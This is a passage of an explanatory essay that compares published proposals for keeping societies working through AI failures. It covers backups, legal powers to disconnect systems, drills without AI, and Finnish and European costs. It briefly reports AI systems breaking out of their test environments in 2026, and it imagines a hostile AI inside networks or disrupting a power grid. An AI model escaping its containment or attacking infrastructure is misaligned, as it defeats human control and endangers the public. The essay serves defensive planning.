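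The state would keep a register of what each top-level function depends on, and a fallback that staff have used. Under the doctrine, a fallback that nobody has tested is only "a hope". In 2017, a flaw in the chips of Estonia's identity cards forced the authorities to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 cards. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were.

Raieste and colleagues also want countries to plan cyber defence the way the Nordic countries plan total defence, with professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens in a single plan. Their doctrine recommends that governments replace old systems faster. Nortal, a technology company that sells digital systems to governments and employs two of the ten authors, could profit from that advice. The advice also needs some care, because an old system that runs without the cloud may be an office's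 best fallback.

Jackson, at the American research organisation RAND, draws on US civil defence in the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His plan starts with individuals. Anyone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account that the agent can't touch. Companies should limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and power and water companies should keep a way to operate without AI. The plan leaves out the most extreme catastrophes but covers damage that AI systems cause without any attacker. Repairing the grid after such an incident might mean clearing false data out of the power company's computers.

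In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired US Special Forces officer George Franco uses Sweden and Taiwan as examples. He wants local stocks of food, fuel and medicine, trained volunteers, and homes with batteries, generators and cash. The United States usually sends help to a disaster area from unaffected regions, but Franco warns that an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once. He would also copy the army's practice of having one main way to communicate and three backups. The essay mentions AI systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026, but it is mainly about cyberattack.

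*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, deals with loss of control most directly. It recommends independent backups, alternative communications and procedures for running essential services at a reduced level. It also recommends keeping human expertise and the right to challenge and reverse decisions, to guard against slow dependence. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't specify which office would hold the backups or how many experts to keep.

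### Who keeps what, and who can switch it off

| Proposal | What people keep | Who holds it | Who may disconnect | How people practise | Danger covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernardi and colleagues | Spare infrastructure, repair plans | Governments, operators | Agencies could remove AI decision-makers | Restart drills | Cyberattack and loss of control, with backups only for cyberattack |
| Raieste and colleagues | Fallbacks for essential functions, cyber reserve | State, companies, allies | Regulator, and defenders with powers granted in advance | Rehearsals on a published schedule | Cyberattack |
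| Jackson | Ways of working without AI | Everyone from households to the national government | Unclear, to be settled beforehand | Emergency exercises that include AI | AI accidents and misuse, short of the extremes |
| Small Wars Journal | Local stocks, home power, low-technology backups | Communities, households, companies | Not specified | Civilian training | Mainly cyberattack |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Independent backups, expertise, decision rights | Essential services and institutions | No office named | Tested response procedures, recovery exercises | Loss of control, sudden or gradual, and misuse |

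Raieste and colleagues make the clearest proposal for disconnection. They want a cyber regulator to be able to suspend an unsafe digital service or force it onto a tested fallback, as an aviation authority can ground a fleet of unsafe aircraft. The law would limit how long the order lasts, and a court could review the order. Defenders would also have legal powers, granted in advance, to act quickly against systems inside the country.

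Jackson argues that emergency powers over data centres need to be settled early. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear whether a local emergency manager could do the same to a data centre because an AI agent inside it seemed to be disrupting the grid. The data centre might also host a hospital's patient records, and its operator might not be able to tell which customer's system was causing the trouble. He therefore wants data centres to develop ways to find and disconnect a single system.

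The Estonian-led doctrine does well on the tests of command and practice, but less well on working without the failed system, because some of its fallbacks are digital too. A second identity service would help if criminals broke into the first, but not if the government had switched off the networks. The doctrine would also let AI contain minor incidents without waiting for a human, which is sensible against a fast attacker but risky if the defending AI is the system that has failed. Franco's stocks and batteries would work without networks and be spread over many homes, but he says little in his essay about who would coordinate them.

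### What the national systems would have to add

Finland, Switzerland, Sweden and Ukraine have stockpiles, trained people and agreements with companies, but they have done much less to prepare for deliberately withdrawing AI. The second column of this table lists published proposals, and the third lists further steps inferred from weaknesses in the national systems.

| Addition | Proposed | Inferred |
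|---|---|---|
| Exercises without AI | Rehearse every essential fallback (Raieste and colleagues) | Withdraw all AI services from a working office for a week |
| Authority to disconnect | Put the powers in law beforehand (Raieste and colleagues) | Name deputies, and decide who may approve reconnection |
| Selective switches | Disconnect one system inside a data centre (Jackson) | Test this while other customers' systems are running |
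| Register of dependence | List suppliers and fallbacks (Raieste and colleagues) | Add the AI model behind each service, and print the list |
| Skilled staff | Retain expertise (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*) | Set a minimum number of people who can do each job without AI |
| Orders people can check | Digital signatures and known official channels (Raieste and colleagues) | Agree on couriers or code words for when networks are off |

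The register should include the AI model because an office could switch suppliers during a failure and the new supplier might resell the same model.

### Twelve euros a year

None of the five proposals includes a budget, so what Finland already pays is the best available guide to their cost. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding*, the stockpile fee, which Finns pay mainly through their electricity bills, should raise about €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The 2024 figures come from *Security of supply and resilience in a changing security environment* by Hagelstam (2025), the agency's director for international affairs. The last column divides each sum by Finland's population of 5.6 million.

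| Item | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile fee, 2024 | €38.3 million | €7 a year |
| Stockpile fee, 2026 estimate | €66 million | €12 a year |
| Stockpile fee, 2027 estimate | €92 million | €16 a year |
| Running costs, from the state budget | €25 million a year | €4.50 a year |
| Agency's balance sheet, 2024 | €2.1 billion | €375 in all |

The balance sheet shows what the agency has accumulated, mostly stockpiled goods, not what it spends each year. But a country starting with nothing would have to buy those goods first. If it raised €12 per person a year and spent all of it on stockpiles, it would need about 31 years to catch up with Finland.

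Households pay only part of the fee directly. Companies and other large users pay much of the rest and presumably recover some of it through their prices. Caruna's *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase* reports that the rate rose from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour in April 2026, before value-added tax. A home that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year now pays about €5.30 annually, including value-added tax.

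These figures leave out the most expensive parts of Finnish preparedness, including conscription. Suppose 20,000 conscripts a year each serve for eight months and could otherwise have produced €3,000 of work a month. Finland would then lose €480 million of work a year, or about €86 per person, on top of what it spends on food, barracks and instructors. Most of that cost is for military defence, so it would be unfair to count all of it as the cost of preparing for an AI failure.

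Shelters are another large cost, which building owners pay. At the Swiss replacement fee of 1,400 francs a place, Finland's 4.8 million places would cost about 6.7 billion francs, or 1,200 francs per Finn. The total is more than three times the supply agency's balance sheet, though actual building costs may differ. A country preparing only for AI failures could save most of this money, since shelters would do little against such failures.

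Companies also pay part of the cost of compulsory stocks and give up working time. If all 750 participants in the TIETO26 food exercise attended for the full three days, they used 2,250 working days, and their employers continued to pay them. Households buy their own tinned food and torches.

Exercises without AI would be an additional cost. In an invented example, 100,000 people in essential offices each cost €60,000 a year and take three times as long over a case without AI. If they all work without it for one week a year, they lose two-thirds of that week's output, worth about €77 million. That is €14 per Finn, close to the yearly stockpile fee. Deciding every twentieth case by hand all year would give staff about seven times as much practice, but it would add 10% to the work, or €600 million. Deciding one case in a hundred by hand would cost €120 million. Judging by this example, maintaining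 people's skills could easily cost more than stockpiling grain.

### What Europe spends

European governments are already spending more on preparedness, for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson et al., 2026), a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes strong systems in some countries and serious weaknesses in others. NATO's members have agreed to spend 1.5% of their national income on security-related purposes, including civil preparedness, infrastructure and cyber defence.

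Finland's national income is roughly €280 billion, so 1.5% would be €4.2 billion a year, or €750 per person. The stockpile fee and the supply agency's running costs together come to about 0.03% of national income. Sweden's civil defence plan costs 37 billion kronor over six years, which is about 580 kronor (a little over €50) per person a year.

The NATO target doesn't show how much preparedness the money will buy. Edwards and colleagues warn that governments may stretch the definition of what counts until it is clearer. A government might include a road bridge strengthened for tanks, which could be worth building but wouldn't help a hospital that had lost its patient records.

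The EU may spend more too. In a 2024 report, Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, suggested that at least 20% of the EU budget should go to security and crisis preparedness. That would be €400 billion of the roughly €2 trillion proposed for 2028–2034, or about €127 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people. Neither target includes money specifically for recovery from an AI failure, but backup power and spare communications would be useful whatever caused the emergency.

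Edwards and colleagues argue that failing to prepare costs far more than preparing, citing the €822 billion that extreme weather cost EU countries between 1980 and 2022. That figure measures the damage, but not how much of it preparation would have prevented. According to Jackson, the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost American companies more than $5 billion. That is about $15 per American, roughly what Finland's stockpile fee costs each Finn in a year. Practised fallbacks would have saved some of that money, but nobody knows how much.

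### Is prevention a better buy?

Money that a government spends on backup generators can't also pay for research that might stop an AI system from escaping control. A formula in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* helps compare the two. If *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance that people then avoid extinction, permanent collapse or permanent loss of control, the risk of a permanent disaster by this route is

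*p* × (1 − *Q*).

Suppose *p* is 10% and *Q* is 60%, so the risk is 4%. Cutting *p* by one percentage point lowers the risk to 3.6%, while raising *Q* by one point lowers it only to 3.9%. With these numbers, a point of prevention reduces the risk four times as much as a point of recovery. Recovery is still the better investment if a point of it costs less than a quarter as much as a point of prevention, but nobody has good figures for either cost. The paper separately counts permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe, so this part of the formula leaves out slow dependence on AI.

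Bernardi and colleagues reply that prevention will get harder as AI becomes cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. It is feasible to supervise a handful of large developers, but perhaps not thousands of small ones. Jackson also supports prevention but thinks it won't be enough on its own.

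Small countries have another reason to invest in recovery. Finland has little say over what American or Chinese companies build, but it can decide whether its waterworks have hand-operated valves. The countries where the largest AI companies are based have more influence over prevention, so the argument for spending on prevention first is stronger there.

Skilled people's time may be a tighter constraint than money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that prevention and recovery may need the same resources. A security engineer testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour can't spend the same week teaching hospital staff to use paper instead of computers. But nurses and retired clerks could do much of that teaching, and a sensible plan would assign it to them.

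### Would a safety net encourage risk?

People who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. A minister who has seen a successful exercise might approve AI control of the water supply sooner than she otherwise would. If preparation halves the harm of each failure, but the government's new confidence doubles the number of failures, the total harm stays the same.

Some supporters of preparation want it to make wider use of AI possible. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a well-adapted society could allow more open release of AI models, which they count as a benefit. Jackson presents resilience as a way for companies and countries to gain more from AI than their rivals. Both positions are reasonable if the protection works, but they also give critics some reason to expect that preparation will lead to greater risk-taking.

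In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to new car safety rules by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies of seat belts mostly found a much smaller effect. The comparison with AI is only partial, because a driver notices a near miss at once, while a ministry may not notice for years that it can no longer work without AI.

The best reply is to let an agency hand an essential task to AI only if its staff have done the task without AI in the past year, with outside inspectors watching. Failing this test would delay the minister's plan for the water supply. Raieste and colleagues already want independent audits for essential systems, because they don't trust organisations to assess themselves.

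### The price of spare staff

A company that keeps staff who can do the work by hand bears an expense that its competitors may avoid. Suppose a haulage firm has a turnover of €30 million a year and a profit of 3%, or €900,000. Keeping five route planners whom the software has made unnecessary would cost about €300,000 a year, a third of that profit. The firm could sack them and do well until the software failed, which might not happen for years.

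Even a careful firm may decide that money spent on preparing would be wasted. Jackson describes a weakest-link problem, in which a failure at a careless supplier can spread to a company that has protected itself. Each firm then has a reason to wait for the others. Edwards and colleagues describe the same tension between efficiency and resilience, and think governments will have to find legal and financial ways to get companies to prepare.

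Governments could require every firm in an industry to keep some planners, so that none loses business by doing so. Another option, proposed by Raieste and colleagues, is for the state to require tested fallbacks in its contracts by default, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to maintain them. This requirement wouldn't cover a haulier with no public-sector customers.

Sharing staff might be the cheapest solution. According to Hagelstam, Finland's supply agency already pays for 35 preparedness experts who work for its contract partners. An industry could keep a group of manual planners in the same way. They would have to practise regularly at each firm and could help only a few firms at a time, while an AI failure might hit every firm at once.

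### Plans that anyone can read

An adversary can learn from published plans what people will do. Raieste and colleagues would therefore publish which kinds of function the state considers essential but keep the technical details secret. They also want a live, machine-readable map of the country's digital systems, showing who supplies each one and where it is exposed. The map would be extremely useful to defenders, but also to a hostile AI system that obtained it. Raieste and colleagues want the state to protect it as heavily as the essential systems themselves. Paper copies might quickly go out of date, but they would be safer from an AI system already inside the network.

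Secrecy has drawbacks too, as Switzerland found with P-26. Publishing the legal powers, the chain of command and the general results of exercises would give an attacker little useful information. The locations of fuel depots and the code words for a shutdown can stay secret.

Since the 19th century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works, and have relied only on keeping the key secret. Preparations for an AI emergency should also work even if the AI system knows about them. A hand-operated valve still closes if an AI system has read the manual, and a household's tinned food is just as useful if everyone knows about it. A fallback that depends on nobody knowing about it is a poor one, because staff have to know about it to practise.
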